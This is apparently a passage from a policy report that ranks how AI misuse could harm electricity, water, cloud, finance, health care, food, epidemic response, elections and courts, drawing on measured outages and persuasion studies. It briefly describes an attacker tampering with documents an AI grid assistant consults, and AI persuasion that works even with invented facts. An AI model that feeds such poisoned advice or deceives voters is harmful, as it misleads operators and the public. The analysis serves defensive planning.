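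Pendleton and colleagues want safeguards now, before changing course becomes too expensive. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on cyber threats they still struggle with. The comparison is persuasive about cost, since designing a manual override into a plant is cheaper than adding one after the plant is finished. It is weaker evidence of how much any particular utility already depends on AI. A utility that uses AI to forecast tomorrow's demand can fall back on last week's figures, but one that lets AI switch power lines may have no backup.

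Owners may not know which kind they have. Thapa and colleagues describe "shadow AI", which staff use without approval or documentation, for example to troubleshoot a fault. They recommend limiting what an AI system can access and do, requiring human approval for some actions, and keeping a way to undo them. Human approval gives little protection, though, if the operator has 30 seconds to decide and no other source of information. In one of their scenarios, an attacker tampers with the documents an AI assistant consults, and a hurried grid operator accepts its plausible but unsafe advice.

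### Does AI help defenders more?

AI also makes skilled labour cheap for the people protecting these systems. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used frontier models to look for configuration errors in a test copy of their research platform, and they found and fixed several real problems. Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests that cover only attacks leave out what AI does for defenders.

Guo and colleagues argued in 2025 that AI would probably favour attackers in the short term, but that defenders could eventually gain the advantage through better testing and more secure software design. They recommended giving defenders early access to models. Their survey of model capabilities is now old, but the argument about timing has held up reasonably well. An attacker needs only one exploitable weakness, while a defender has to find many, decide which matter and fix them without breaking anything.

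The balance between attackers and defenders therefore depends on how quickly an owner can fix the flaws that models find. A software company that discovers 50 flaws on Monday and fixes them by Friday may well end up safer than before. A waterworks that has to wait for its annual shutdown to fix its flaws gains little from discovering them early, and attackers with similar models can find and exploit the same flaws before the shutdown.

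The OT Cyber Coalition wants the US government to support AI defences for operational technology alongside basic security and resilience. The coalition is an industry group with an interest in more spending on such protection. Its report, *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. The discussions are a useful guide to what practitioners want, but they don't measure whether AI defences work in a running plant. A defensive system that can disconnect equipment also needs limits, because a false alarm could lead the system to cause the outage it is supposed to prevent.

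For systems that are slow to change, the most useful defensive finding may be one that staff can act on without a repair. If a waterworks learns in March of a flaw it cannot fix until August, it can still disconnect the affected controller, put an operator on site and check that the spare pump starts.

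## Which infrastructure and economic systems could be damaged most?

Whether a government should spend first on protecting waterworks, power grids or hospitals depends on what would happen if each one failed. Analysts can compare these systems by the severity criteria already described and by which other systems each one depends on. They also need a worst credible outcome for each system, meaning the worst failure whose steps engineers can explain, rather than the worst anyone can imagine.

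Most of the numbers come from three measured failures: a blackout in Spain and Portugal, the payment outage that followed it in Spain, and a ransomware attack on a US claims processor. None of them was an AI attack, but the losses would have been much the same if someone had used AI to stop these services.

### Electricity

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) reports that the outage lasted around ten hours and affected regions with about 55 million people. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, reports that it was Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years. ENTSO-E set up a panel of 49 experts to find the cause.

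The panel found a combination of causes, all technical. Generators disconnect to avoid damage when the grid's voltage gets too high, but many of the Spanish ones had also been helping to hold the voltage down. Each disconnection therefore pushed the voltage up and led to more disconnections. According to ENTSO-E's briefing for journalists, *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), three groups of generators producing about 2,000 megawatts dropped out within 20 seconds, and four seconds later Spain lost its main links to France and Morocco. The grid's automatic defences cut off some customers, which helps when there is too little power but could not stop a blackout caused by high voltage.

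*Blackout in Spain*, a study of the emergency medical services, reports that Spain's grid operator ruled out cyberterrorism the day after the blackout and that a government report in June blamed a technical failure. It also reports that 55 per cent of Spain's supply was back by 22:55. Konstantinoudis and Riou put the figure at about 99 per cent by 07:00 the next morning. Engineers could reconnect to the rest of Europe's grid, which was working normally. Recovery was probably also quick because most of the generators had shut down to prevent damage and only needed restarting.

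Estimates of the cost differ more than elevenfold:

- CaixaBank Research's *The economic impact of the blackout in detail* puts the effect on Spain's GDP at less than €400 million. Household spending fell by 34 per cent on the day, but people made up more than half of it over the next two days.
- The Spanish government gave a preliminary upper limit of €800 million, according to Catalan News' *Spain estimates blackout losses at up to €800m* (2025).
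- The Olive Press' *Spain could suffer over €4 billion in losses from historic blackout* (2025) reported a possible €4.5 billion in lost output.

CaixaBank's estimate is probably too low as a measure of harm, because it assumes that the blackout affected only household spending and not, for instance, exports or investment. It also leaves out the harm of spending a day stuck on a train. FEMA's figure of $199 per person per day, which does include the effect on households, comes to $83 for ten hours, or about $3.7 billion for the roughly 45 million people on the Spanish mainland. FEMA's figure reflects American prices and incomes, so this total may be close to the highest estimate only by chance.

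The death toll is uncertain too. Officials attributed eight deaths to the blackout, seven in Spain and one in Portugal. Four of them involved fires or fumes from candles, heaters and generators that people used in place of mains power. Konstantinoudis and Riou instead compared all deaths with the number expected without a blackout. They found 167 extra deaths in Spain over three days, with a plausible range of 28 to 300, and no clear increase in Portugal. Women aged 85 and over accounted for most of the increase. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) used Spain's monitoring system to estimate 147 extra deaths there, but the range ran from 35 fewer deaths than expected to 330 more.

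Over the whole week the increase was no longer clear, possibly because some very frail people had died only a few days earlier than they otherwise would have. This matters for the ranking because, at FEMA's $12.5 million per life, 167 deaths represent a loss of about $2.1 billion, several times CaixaBank's estimate of the economic loss. An analyst who counts three days of deaths will therefore treat loss of life as the blackout's main harm, though counting the full week may put the economic loss first.

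A blackout could be worse than Spain's. A 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States raised non-accidental deaths by about 25 per cent, according to research that Konstantinoudis and Riou cite, compared with 2.4 per cent in Spain, where the weather was mild that day. An outage could also last much longer if large transformers were destroyed, because utilities often wait more than a year to replace them. At FEMA's flat daily rate, 10 million people without power for 30 days would lose about $60 billion. Multiplying up the deaths from a ten-hour outage would not give the death toll, because by the second week hospitals would be short of generator fuel and homes would be short of many other essentials.

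### Water

A water failure usually affects fewer people than a blackout, because most water networks serve one town or city and a burst main in one does not lower the pressure in the next. A single failure could still affect many towns at once if their utilities use the same control equipment or the same remote maintenance company.

Shops and tankers can replace only part of a city's piped water. They can supply the few litres a day that each person drinks, but households also use well over 100 litres per person a day for washing and toilets, and no fleet of tankers can deliver that to a city for long. Hospitals need water for cleaning and dialysis, and fire crews need pressure in the hydrants.

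FEMA values the loss of drinking water at $138 per person per day, compared with $199 for electricity. But most toilets also stop flushing when running water is lost, and FEMA values the loss of wastewater service at another $66. Together, the two water losses come to $204, slightly more than electricity. This sum is only a rough guide because the two figures may overlap, but water's rank can depend on whether the analyst treats drinking water and wastewater as one service or two.

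How quickly a water supply recovers depends on what went wrong. Staff can restart an undamaged pump in minutes, but if the water becomes unsafe, they have to flush the pipes and wait for laboratory tests. Contamination is the worst credible outcome for one town because people will have drunk some of the water before the first warning. Over a wider area, a power cut that outlasts the tanks and backup generators may be more likely to stop the supply than anything that happens inside a waterworks.

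Water's place in the ranking is much less certain than electricity's, because this report has no measured case of a water failure to compare with the Iberian blackout. Konstantinoudis and Riou list water and sanitation failures among the ways a blackout can kill, but their method counts deaths from all causes together, so it can't isolate the deaths those failures caused. RAND's high rating for water supply concerned climate hazards, so it can't substitute for a measured case.

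### Communications and cloud computing

The blackout also showed that a communications failure can spread beyond the power cut that causes it. In many parts of Spain, the networks took up to two hours longer than power to return. Online spending also fell in the Spanish islands, which never lost electricity. CaixaBank Research suggests that the shops' servers were probably on the mainland, so a customer in the Canaries could have had power and a working phone but been unable to place an order.

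Cloud computing, in which companies rent computers and storage from a large provider, makes this kind of dependence common. *Strengthening the crisis-preparedness community in an interconnected world*, a speech from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), the international body that monitors financial risks, describes a Google Cloud failure in London on 20 October. The failure disrupted the payments company Revolut's app, card payments, transfers and cash withdrawals, as well as services at several other financial firms. A customer with a backup account at another firm may have found that both firms rented from the same provider.

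A company that runs on one cloud cannot quickly move to another, because its software and data are built around the first. Phone users have more options, since they can sometimes switch networks or borrow a neighbour's connection. The company can prepare by keeping copies elsewhere, but it then pays for capacity it may never need.

Most outages of this kind end within hours, once the provider reverses the change that caused them. The CrowdStrike failure, however, took about ten days to clear up, and it also affected hospitals, where losing computers can hurt people. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* used internet measurements to find disrupted services at 759 US hospitals. Of nearly 1,100 services, more than 400 had some connection with patient care, while the other 58.5 per cent were either unrelated to it or impossible to classify. The measurements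 cannot show whether a patient came to harm.

The worst credible outcome is probably the loss of data. If a failure at a cloud provider destroyed or altered the records of thousands of customers, along with the backups they kept there, each customer would have to work out what it owned, owed and had promised. Providers keep several copies in different places to prevent this, and defeating all of them would take far more than an ordinary outage. There seems to be no good public measurement of the cost of even a week without a major cloud provider.

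### Finance and payments

Cremades, Esandi and Pérez (2025) documented a payment outage in unusual detail in *The impact of the 28 April 2025 blackout on Spain's payment systems*. The blackout disrupted payments until both power and communications returned. From noon to midnight, Spaniards spent €340.2 million by card, down 55 per cent from €756.8 million on a comparable Monday three weeks earlier. Payments through Bizum, a popular service for sending money by phone, fell by more than 75 per cent. Fewer than 4 per cent of cash machines had backup power to keep them running.

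Yet the banks' central systems hardly failed. The system that settles payments between Spanish banks ran throughout, with some delays. Card terminals had batteries that last about 24 hours in normal use. Sales fell mainly because small shops had no power for their tills and scales, and many closed. At the worst moments, these shops made over 80 per cent fewer card sales than normal. Large shops did nearly normal business in the early afternoon because more of them had generators and some could accept a card and PIN without a connection. The cheapest way to keep payments going in a blackout may therefore be to put generators in supermarkets, though few banks would think of buying them.

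Cash was the main substitute. *How do we pay when the power goes out?*, González Constán's article for Spain's central bank, describes how coins and notes kept purchases going in places where the blackout lasted almost 24 hours. But cash helps only people who already have some when the power fails. When the cash machines came back on 29 April, withdrawals jumped, probably because people wanted cash in case of another blackout.

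We can infer little from the Spanish figures about what would happen if settlement between banks stopped, because it kept working. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) mention a February 2025 outage at TARGET, which settles payments between eurozone banks, and a 2023 technical problem at the Bank of England's equivalent. They see both as evidence that an operational fault can spill over into the main financial markets.

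### From a failed payment to a shortage of cash

A payment failure can spread through finance even after engineers have fixed it, because people act on what they think it means. If a company has to pay its staff at five and the $2 million it expects from a customer at noon doesn't arrive, it borrows from its bank or delays the wages. Other companies waiting for money do the same, and those with spare cash hold on to it in case their own incoming payments fail. Everybody then wants cash on the same afternoon, though nobody has become poorer yet.

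Depositors then have to guess why their bank's app isn't working, because from outside a faulty server looks the same as a bank that has run out of money. They can easily move their savings elsewhere as soon as the app returns, and according to the FSB speech, digital banking lets deposits move at extraordinary speed.

A hypothetical bank shows why this is dangerous. It has $100 billion in deposits and holds $10 billion of cash, $20 billion of bonds and $78 billion of loans. The $8 billion by which its assets exceed its deposits is its cushion against losses. If customers withdraw $20 billion, the bank uses up its cash and has to raise another $10 billion by selling bonds.

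If the bank is the only seller, it may get close to the full price. If the same fault has hit ten banks and they all sell similar bonds, the price falls. Each 1 per cent fall costs the bank $200 million across all its bonds, including those it keeps. A 25 per cent fall would cost $5 billion and leave a cushion of $3 billion. A 40 per cent fall would use up all $8 billion, making a bank that was sound before the outage insolvent. The mass withdrawals would themselves have given each depositor good reason to leave.

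A central bank can usually break this chain by lending the bank $10 billion against its bonds, so that it doesn't have to sell them. The loan addresses a shortage of cash, but it helps less if an attacker has altered the bank's records, because the central bank can't tell which customer owned what. Wrong balances at several banks may therefore be worse than a longer outage that leaves every balance correct.

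The main international financial bodies now treat this as a realistic danger. On 31 August 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2026) released a letter that Andrew Bailey, who chairs it, had written to the G20's finance ministers and the heads of its central banks. Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, named cyber risk as the most immediate concern about frontier AI. He asked governments to support the safe release of models, and asked financial firms to make sure that they could recover and that the technology companies they depend on were resilient. In its introduction to the letter, the FSB (2026) said frontier AI may change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk enough to undermine confidence across the market.

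In the same letter, Bailey warns that investors are using more borrowed money in share markets where prices are already high. He presents this as a separate danger, but the two could combine. Investors who have borrowed against their shares may have to sell when prices fall, so an outage that frightened the market would cause more forced selling in these conditions than in a calmer year.

In May, the International Monetary Fund's *Financial stability risks mount as artificial intelligence fuels cyberattacks* (2026) described a similar sequence, warning that models can find weaknesses in widely used software faster than firms can repair them, so that many institutions become vulnerable at once. This could disrupt payments, undermine confidence, and cause cash shortages and forced sales. According to the article, the risk was lower at the time because few people had access to the most capable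 models and because specialised banking software was harder to attack than open-source software. The IMF expected both protections to weaken quickly. By the end of the year, access had already widened, as the AI Security Institute's tests of downloadable models show.

Neither the FSB nor the IMF puts a probability on such a crisis, and no past cyberattack has caused one. Their warnings are best read as expert accounts of how one could happen. Adrian and colleagues, who work at the IMF but write in their own names, add that poorer countries may be more exposed because their banks use the same software as banks elsewhere but often take longer to install fixes.

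### Food supply

The payment records from Spain also contain some of the little evidence available on food. Card payments at supermarkets fell 63 per cent, from €46 million to €17 million. Payments in a separate category, for large retail chains and food sellers, fell only 35 per cent, from €225 million to €147 million. Cremades and colleagues found that some large shops took over part of the demand from others, but people in a town with one small grocer would not have had another shop to turn to.

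Disruptions to food supplies take longer to cause harm than those to electricity or communications, because most households have food at home and can shop a day later. One day's sales are therefore a poor measure of hunger. People can also easily substitute one food for another, such as rice for bread.

Those advantages disappear if the failure lasts. Refrigerated stock spoils within days of a power cut, and many shops rely on frequent deliveries, which require fuel for lorries, working warehouse software and a way to pay suppliers. A food shortage is therefore most likely to come at the end of a series of failures that began in another system. In the worst credible outcome, a region's shops stay empty for weeks because several of these systems are down at the same time. A disease that destroyed a major crop would develop more slowly, but recovery could take a full growing season. There seems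 to be no good estimate of the deaths or costs that either event would cause in a rich country today.

### Health care

Change Healthcare, part of the insurer UnitedHealth Group, is a real counterpart to the claims processor in the earlier example of the woman collecting her tablets. It checks patients' insurance, passes on prescriptions and sends hospitals' claims to insurers. According to the American Hospital Association (AHA), it handles 15 billion US health transactions a year and touches one in every three patient records.

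On 21 February 2024, a Russian criminal group called ALPHV BlackCat locked large parts of Change Healthcare's systems with ransomware, software that makes data unusable until the victim pays. AAFP's *Change Healthcare cyberattack and outage*, a guide for family doctors, says most of the systems were working again by late April.

After the attack, hospitals still had their doctors, beds and machines, but money stopped arriving. Of the roughly 1,000 hospitals that responded to AHA (2024) in March, 94 per cent reported financial harm and more than 80 per cent said the attack had affected their cash flow. Nearly 60 per cent of those with affected cash flow put the effect on revenue at $1 million a day or more. That is nearly half of all respondents, with a combined effect of at least about $480 million a day. Most of this revenue was probably delayed rather than lost. The association represents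 hospitals and wanted help for them, and the worst affected hospitals may have been the most likely to respond.

A delay can still be serious. Nixon Peabody's *Change Healthcare cybersecurity breach impact on healthcare providers* (2025), a law firm's account, explains that many providers use each month's claims to pay for staff and supplies, so the computer failure left them short of cash. The AHA later found that the harm depended partly on a hospital's cash reserves and whether it already had another supplier.

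After the attack, 67 per cent of hospitals surveyed said that changing to another processor was difficult or very difficult, and 81 per cent said their workarounds were only somewhat successful, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *94% of hospitals take financial hit from Change hack*. The two months of disruption suggest that the company was hard to replace, which an analyst might have missed by looking only at a list of competitors.

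In the survey, 74 per cent of hospitals also reported that the attack directly affected patient care, including through delays in getting insurers to approve treatment. But nobody seems to have reliably counted the people who became sicker or died. The figure that appears most often is the 192.7 million people whose data the attack exposed, which Becker's Hospital Review's *Change Healthcare data breach toll reaches 192.7 million* attributes to the company. That figure measures lost privacy, so it doesn't show how many people had their treatment delayed. UnitedHealth's spending on its response is better documented, at $3.1 billion in 2024 according to Cybersecurity Dive, but it leaves out most of what hospitals and patients lost.

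Attacks on hospitals' own computers do more direct harm to fewer people. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware spread to parts of England's National Health Service. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* found that admissions at infected hospitals fell by 6 per cent and that the hospitals cancelled 13,500 appointments. A worse attack is easy to imagine, because someone found a way to switch WannaCry off on the first day. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a review of cases from around the world, describes a French hospital that cancelled operations because it had lost the digital records proving that its instruments were sterile. Elsewhere, staff lost the use of networked fridges for blood products. In the worst credible case, many hospitals would lose such systems during an emergency that was already filling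 their beds.

### Why an epidemic fits badly on the list

One such emergency is an epidemic, which someone could use AI to help start. Biological misuse is hard to rank among threats to infrastructure because it can hurt people without making any system fail. A pathogen, meaning a virus or other microbe that causes disease, can infect people even if every power station, bank and waterworks is working.

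A list limited to services that could stop running might therefore leave out the form of misuse that could kill the most people. Ranking the systems that limit deaths once a disease is spreading would fix this. The main ones are hospitals, the production of vaccines and medicines, and disease surveillance, which detects and identifies unusual illness.

The severity formula also has to change for epidemics, because the number of people affected grows. If 100 people are infected and the number doubles every five days, there are 6,400 cases after 30 days and 25,600 after 40. If surveillance finds the disease on day 30 instead of day 40, officials start with a quarter as many cases. Growth slows as people become immune or stay at home, but early in an epidemic, finding it ten days sooner makes about this much difference.

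Hospitals then determine how many of the sick survive. With 2.5 beds per 1,000 people, the Australian figure given earlier, a city of 1 million has 2,500 beds. If four in five are occupied, 500 are free. If one infected person in 20 needs a bed, those 500 fill up once 10,000 people are ill at the same time, which in this example happens after about 33 days. Patients who arrive later, including people with heart attacks, may die of conditions the hospital could have treated a week earlier.

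Recovery time in a pandemic depends largely on vaccine production. The first Covid-19 vaccines reached the public about a year after the disease appeared, which was exceptionally fast, and countries have officially reported more than 7 million deaths from it. Other services in the ranking recover when engineers repair something, but in a pandemic most people stay at risk until factories have made enough doses and nurses have given them. A country with no production of its own may therefore wait longest.

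The possible harm is large, but that does not mean AI makes it likely. In the trial described earlier, novices with mid-2025 models did not perform significantly better in the laboratory. Disease surveillance, hospital capacity and vaccine production would still be worth having if no one misused a model this way, because natural epidemics will continue.

### Comparing the systems

The table gives health care and epidemic response separate rows because they fail in very different ways. Where a row is missing evidence, its other entries are based partly or mostly on reasoning.

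| System | People affected | Substitutes | Recovery time | Main dependences | Worst credible outcome | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | A region or country; about 55 million in 2025 | Generators, for the few who have them | About a day if equipment survives; months or more if large transformers don't | Communications, fuel | A region without power for weeks in extreme heat or cold | Deaths in an outage lasting weeks |
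| Water | Usually one town or city | Bottled water and tankers for drinking; almost nothing for toilets and hydrants | Minutes to weeks | Electricity, treatment chemicals | People drink unsafe water before anyone warns them | Measured deaths, cost and recovery time |
| Communications and cloud | Millions, often in several countries | Another phone network; few quick options for cloud customers | Hours to about ten days | Electricity, shared software | Thousands of organisations lose both data and backups | Cost of a cloud failure lasting a week |
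| Finance and payments | Almost everyone | Cash, another bank, paying later | About a day in Spain; unknown if records are wrong | Electricity, communications, cloud | Several banks cannot pay and depositors rush to leave | Losses if settlement stopped for days |
| Health care | One hospital's patients, or most of a country's if a shared supplier fails | Other hospitals, paper records, another supplier | About two months for Change Healthcare | Electricity, water, software, claims payments | Many hospitals lose their systems in an emergency | Deaths from the Change Healthcare attack |
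| Epidemic response | Potentially everyone | Avoiding contact, which buys time | Months to years | Laboratories, hospital staff, vaccine factories | A deadly disease spreads widely before a vaccine exists | How much AI raises the chance of an attack |
| Food supply | Up to a whole region | Other shops, other foods, stocks at home | Days after a short outage; a season after a lost harvest | Electricity, payments, fuel, transport | Shops stay empty for weeks | Almost everything except one day's sales |

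Electricity ranks high whether deaths, money or duration counts most. An outage affects more people at once than the failure of any other system that engineers run. It can kill within days, and could last a long time if transformers are damaged. Most of the other systems in the table also depend on electricity. An analyst using the dependence model could count the same harm twice, but the direct losses in Spain alone are enough to keep electricity near the top.

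Epidemic response also ranks high under most weightings. It comes first if deaths matter most, and a pandemic lasts longer and can cost more than any blackout on record. It ranks much lower only if the analyst compares systems by the damage they suffer in an average year, or includes only services that an attacker could switch off. Both choices are hard to defend in a list meant to show where misuse could do the most damage.

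The other systems depend more on the weights:

- Finance comes close to the top if money counts most, and much lower if deaths do. People can live for a few days on cash and credit from a shopkeeper, although a long banking crisis would harm health through lost jobs and unpaid hospitals.
- Communications and cloud computing rank high by the number of people affected and by money, but most failures are short. Their place rises if lost data, which could take months to rebuild, counts as part of the outage.
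- Health care ranks high by deaths. A single hospital affects too few people to compete with a power grid, but a supplier that most hospitals share can.
- Water ranks high by deaths and duration within one town. Nationally it ranks below electricity unless many utilities could fail together.
- Food ranks low in a failure of a few days and near the top in one of several weeks.

The gaps in the table could distort this order, because ranking only by measured losses would put the well-documented systems first. Banks record every payment, so the effects of a payment outage can be measured precisely, while a water company may keep no comparable record of who went without water and what happened to them.

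Better figures for recovery time would probably help most. At FEMA's rates, a loss of drinking water has to last 44 per cent longer than a loss of electricity to do the same harm per person, so six days without water is about equal to four days without power. A water company therefore cannot tell its government where it belongs on the list unless it knows whether replacing a damaged treatment system would take three days or three months.

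## Can harm to elections, courts and public information be ranked on the same scale?

A failing court may stay open, unlike a failing waterworks. Clerks still accept papers and judges still sign orders, but the orders come too late to help or rest on forged evidence, and people gradually stop bringing their disputes. Elections, news organisations and identity checks can also keep running while people lose good reason to trust the results. Because there is no outage to measure, an analyst has no recovery time to put into the severity formula.

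The damage may also appear late. Suppose a candidate loses an election because of a forged recording, but nothing looks wrong at the time. A year later, the forger confesses. By then the winner has passed laws and appointed judges, and the confession gives voters a new reason to doubt other results that were sound.

Analysts can still measure parts of these harms, and the table suggests how for four functions.

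| Function | What failure would look like | What someone could measure | Is recovery possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding elections | The declared winner is not the one voters chose, or the loser cannot check the count | Voters wrongly turned away; whether officials publish a checkable count by the deadline | Partly: officials can recount or rerun the vote, but cannot undo everything the wrong winner did |
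| Deciding cases and claims | Decisions come too late or rest on false evidence | Waiting times, unread filings, decisions reversed because of forgery | Mostly for a backlog; often not for someone who has already lost a home |
| Informing the public | People cannot find out in time whether an important claim is true | The share who believe a particular false claim; hours until a correction reaches them | Often for one claim; nobody knows how long general distrust lasts |
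| Confirming identity | Impostors get through, or genuine people cannot | Fraud losses; genuine applicants refused | Yes for a stolen password; not fully for a copied face or voice |

AI misuse can cause these failures in two ways. It can change what people believe through persuasion or deception, as when a forged recording turns voters against a candidate. It can also overwhelm bodies that have to read every filing, claim or comment by sending them too many, even if everything in them is true. A fact-checker can help with the forged recording, but an office that receives 10,000 honest letters needs more staff or a faster way to sort them.

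### A contest between AI and champion debaters

The most thorough test of AI persuasion so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026), which reports four experiments in which AI models or human persuaders held text conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three experiments, participants rated how much they agreed with a UK policy position on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or to one of six AI models from four companies. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

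The AI models shifted participants' views by about 13 points more than the control conversation did, a larger shift than any human group produced, even though the human experts were skilled and well prepared. These experts were debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy positions themselves, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

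| Human persuaders | Points they moved participants | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching lasted about eight hours and let debaters see what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

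The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Debaters took about 95 seconds to send 54 words, while the AI sent 294 words in under a second. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match the debaters, it only tied with the coached group. It also made fewer checkable factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of about 37.

Those claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion when they were inaccurate as when they were accurate. How much participants thought their partner had made up was almost unrelated to how much was false. This is worrying because a dishonest campaign would lose little by letting its AI invent facts.

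A fourth experiment tested behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. People who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and people who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

### Why the result does not carry over to an election

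Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether anyone changed their vote. People can agree more with a policy and still support the same party, for reasons such as loyalty or dislike of the alternative. An earlier study by much the same team, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), found that AI could also persuade people to sign real petitions and donate money. But its effects on attitudes did not correlate with its effects on behaviour, so a 13-point change of opinion is a poor guide to how people will vote.

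The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and there was no detectable effect on a new donation.

A hypothetical election shows why timing and reach matter so much. One million people vote, and the winner leads by 20,000 votes. To reverse the result, a campaign has to get 10,001 of the winner's voters to switch to the loser. Suppose, generously, that each point of persuasion in the experiment makes 1 per cent of the people reached switch. The campaign would need conversations with about 78,000 of the winner's voters if it held them just before the vote, but about 526,000 if it held them months earlier. The winner has only 510,000 voters, so the early campaign would fail.

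Even 78,000 conversations of 14 minutes would be hard to arrange, because participants in the experiments were paid, whereas most voters would close the window. The other side can also use AI, and its conversations may cancel some of the effect. Warnings may also help, since *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that they reduced the effect of AI persuasion by about 48 per cent in the combined results of a series of experiments.

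Election campaigns are also meant to persuade. If an AI changes 10,001 votes with accurate arguments and voters know who is behind it, many people would call the result fair. To count damage, an analyst therefore has to find deception, concealment or interference with voting, not just a change in opinion.

### Evidence from real elections

Nobody seems to have published a reliable estimate of how many votes AI has changed in a real election. The best evidence that the effect is small is indirect. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of AI's political uses in Taiwan and India, reports that people made less deceptive use of generative AI in the 2024 elections around the world than researchers had expected. Many of the uses it describes were openly artificial or promotional, such as flattering images of a candidate. Hackenburg and colleagues cite 59 randomised experiments in which political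 advertising had consistently small effects.

This evidence makes it unlikely that AI deception decided many elections in 2024, but it is weaker evidence about 2026. Models are much better now, and Hackenburg and colleagues report that campaigns and covert influence operations have begun using AI for two-way text conversations with voters. Adverts cannot answer a voter's objections, so their small effects may not hold for these conversations.

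AI could also damage an election without changing any votes. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) cites research suggesting that candidates' use of AI-generated content can make people distrust elections and democracy in general, not just the candidate who used it. If enough voters believe forgeries decided the result, the loser may refuse to accept it even if the forgeries had no effect.

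Officials then need to settle the question. For election manipulation, Bernardi and colleagues suggest transparent investigations and, in extreme cases, running the election again. A rerun gives people back their vote, but it takes months to organise and may reward whoever caused the trouble if their side was losing. An investigation is cheaper, and more likely to convince people if officials have kept paper ballots or other records that both sides can check.

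### When false information can be corrected

Before Ireland's presidential election in 2025, a forged video falsely announced that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) says the video came down after people reported it for breaking the platform's rules. Connolly won the election.

The video's claim that the candidate had withdrawn was specific and easy to disprove, since she could say that she was still running. Researchers could have measured the harm by asking voters each day whether they believed it. She won, but without such a survey it is unclear how many people the video misled.

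Vaguer harms are harder to track. The World Internet Conference report uses an OECD monitor that collects media reports of AI incidents and hazards. The monitor recorded about 2,700 in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. But these totals also depend on what journalists cover and how the monitor sorts their articles. If local newspapers closed and nobody was left to report the incidents, the totals could fall even as public information got worse.

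### Courts with more to read

Courts provide much better data because they record every filing. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million civil cases in US federal courts, excluding those brought by prisoners. For nearly two decades, about 11 per cent of cases involved someone without a lawyer. By the 2025 financial year, that share had risen to 16.8 per cent, and the number of such cases from an average of about 23,000 a year to more than 41,000.

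The rise was concentrated in cases where the main task is to write a clear account of what happened, such as civil rights complaints. It barely appeared in patent cases and others that need long expert work. An AI-text detector also flagged 18 per cent of a sample of complaints from early 2026, up from 1 per cent in 2023. The timing and pattern fit AI use well, though Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved the cause.

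Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found nearly the same rise in a separate analysis of about 2.8 million filings. Complaints that looked AI-written cited more law than others, but judges dismissed 61.1 per cent of them, compared with 53.6 per cent of the rest. Most came from people who had not appeared in the sample before, so a few repeat filers cannot explain the increase.

Very little of the rise in court filings by people without lawyers is misuse. Most of these people presumably believe they have a case, and some could never have afforded a lawyer. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports that people without lawyers still win fewer than 1 per cent of cases. But Cohen-Sasson points out that if the success rate stays the same while filings rise, more people win. An analyst therefore can't count every extra filing as harm.

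The court figures are useful for studying misuse because they show what happens when writing takes less work but reading takes as much as before. Shah and Levy found that by mid-2025, cases without lawyers were producing 158 per cent more docket entries (records of motions, orders and other steps) per court in their first six months than before AI. The share of these cases that finished within six months had not changed, so an official who watched only waiting times would have missed the increase.

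Waiting times can stay normal until a court runs out of spare capacity. Suppose a court can process 100 filings a day and normally gets 95. Someone uses AI to send it another 100 a day for 20 working days. The backlog grows by 95 a day and reaches 1,900. When the extra filings stop, the court can reduce the backlog by only five a day, so it needs 380 working days, or about a year and a half, to catch up. If the court could process 110 filings a day, the same attack would leave a backlog of 1,700, which it could clear in about 113 working days.

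An institution flooded with filings can therefore have a recovery time, and a little spare capacity makes it much shorter. An attack of this size would cost $810,000 in a US federal court, where the fee for each of the 2,000 new cases is $405. It would be much cheaper against an office that accepts complaints or comments for free.

Judges describe similar pressure from people who are already in a case. In Law360's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload*, a Washington State judge says that a person without a lawyer used to file one or two motions and can now file ten in 20 minutes. By the time of the article, California had added more than twice as many people to its list of vexatious litigants in 2026 as in all of 2022. That list may be a closer measure of misuse than the total number of filings, because it names people who repeatedly bring meritless or harassing cases. Law360 cautions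 that AI's share of the extra work is hard to quantify.

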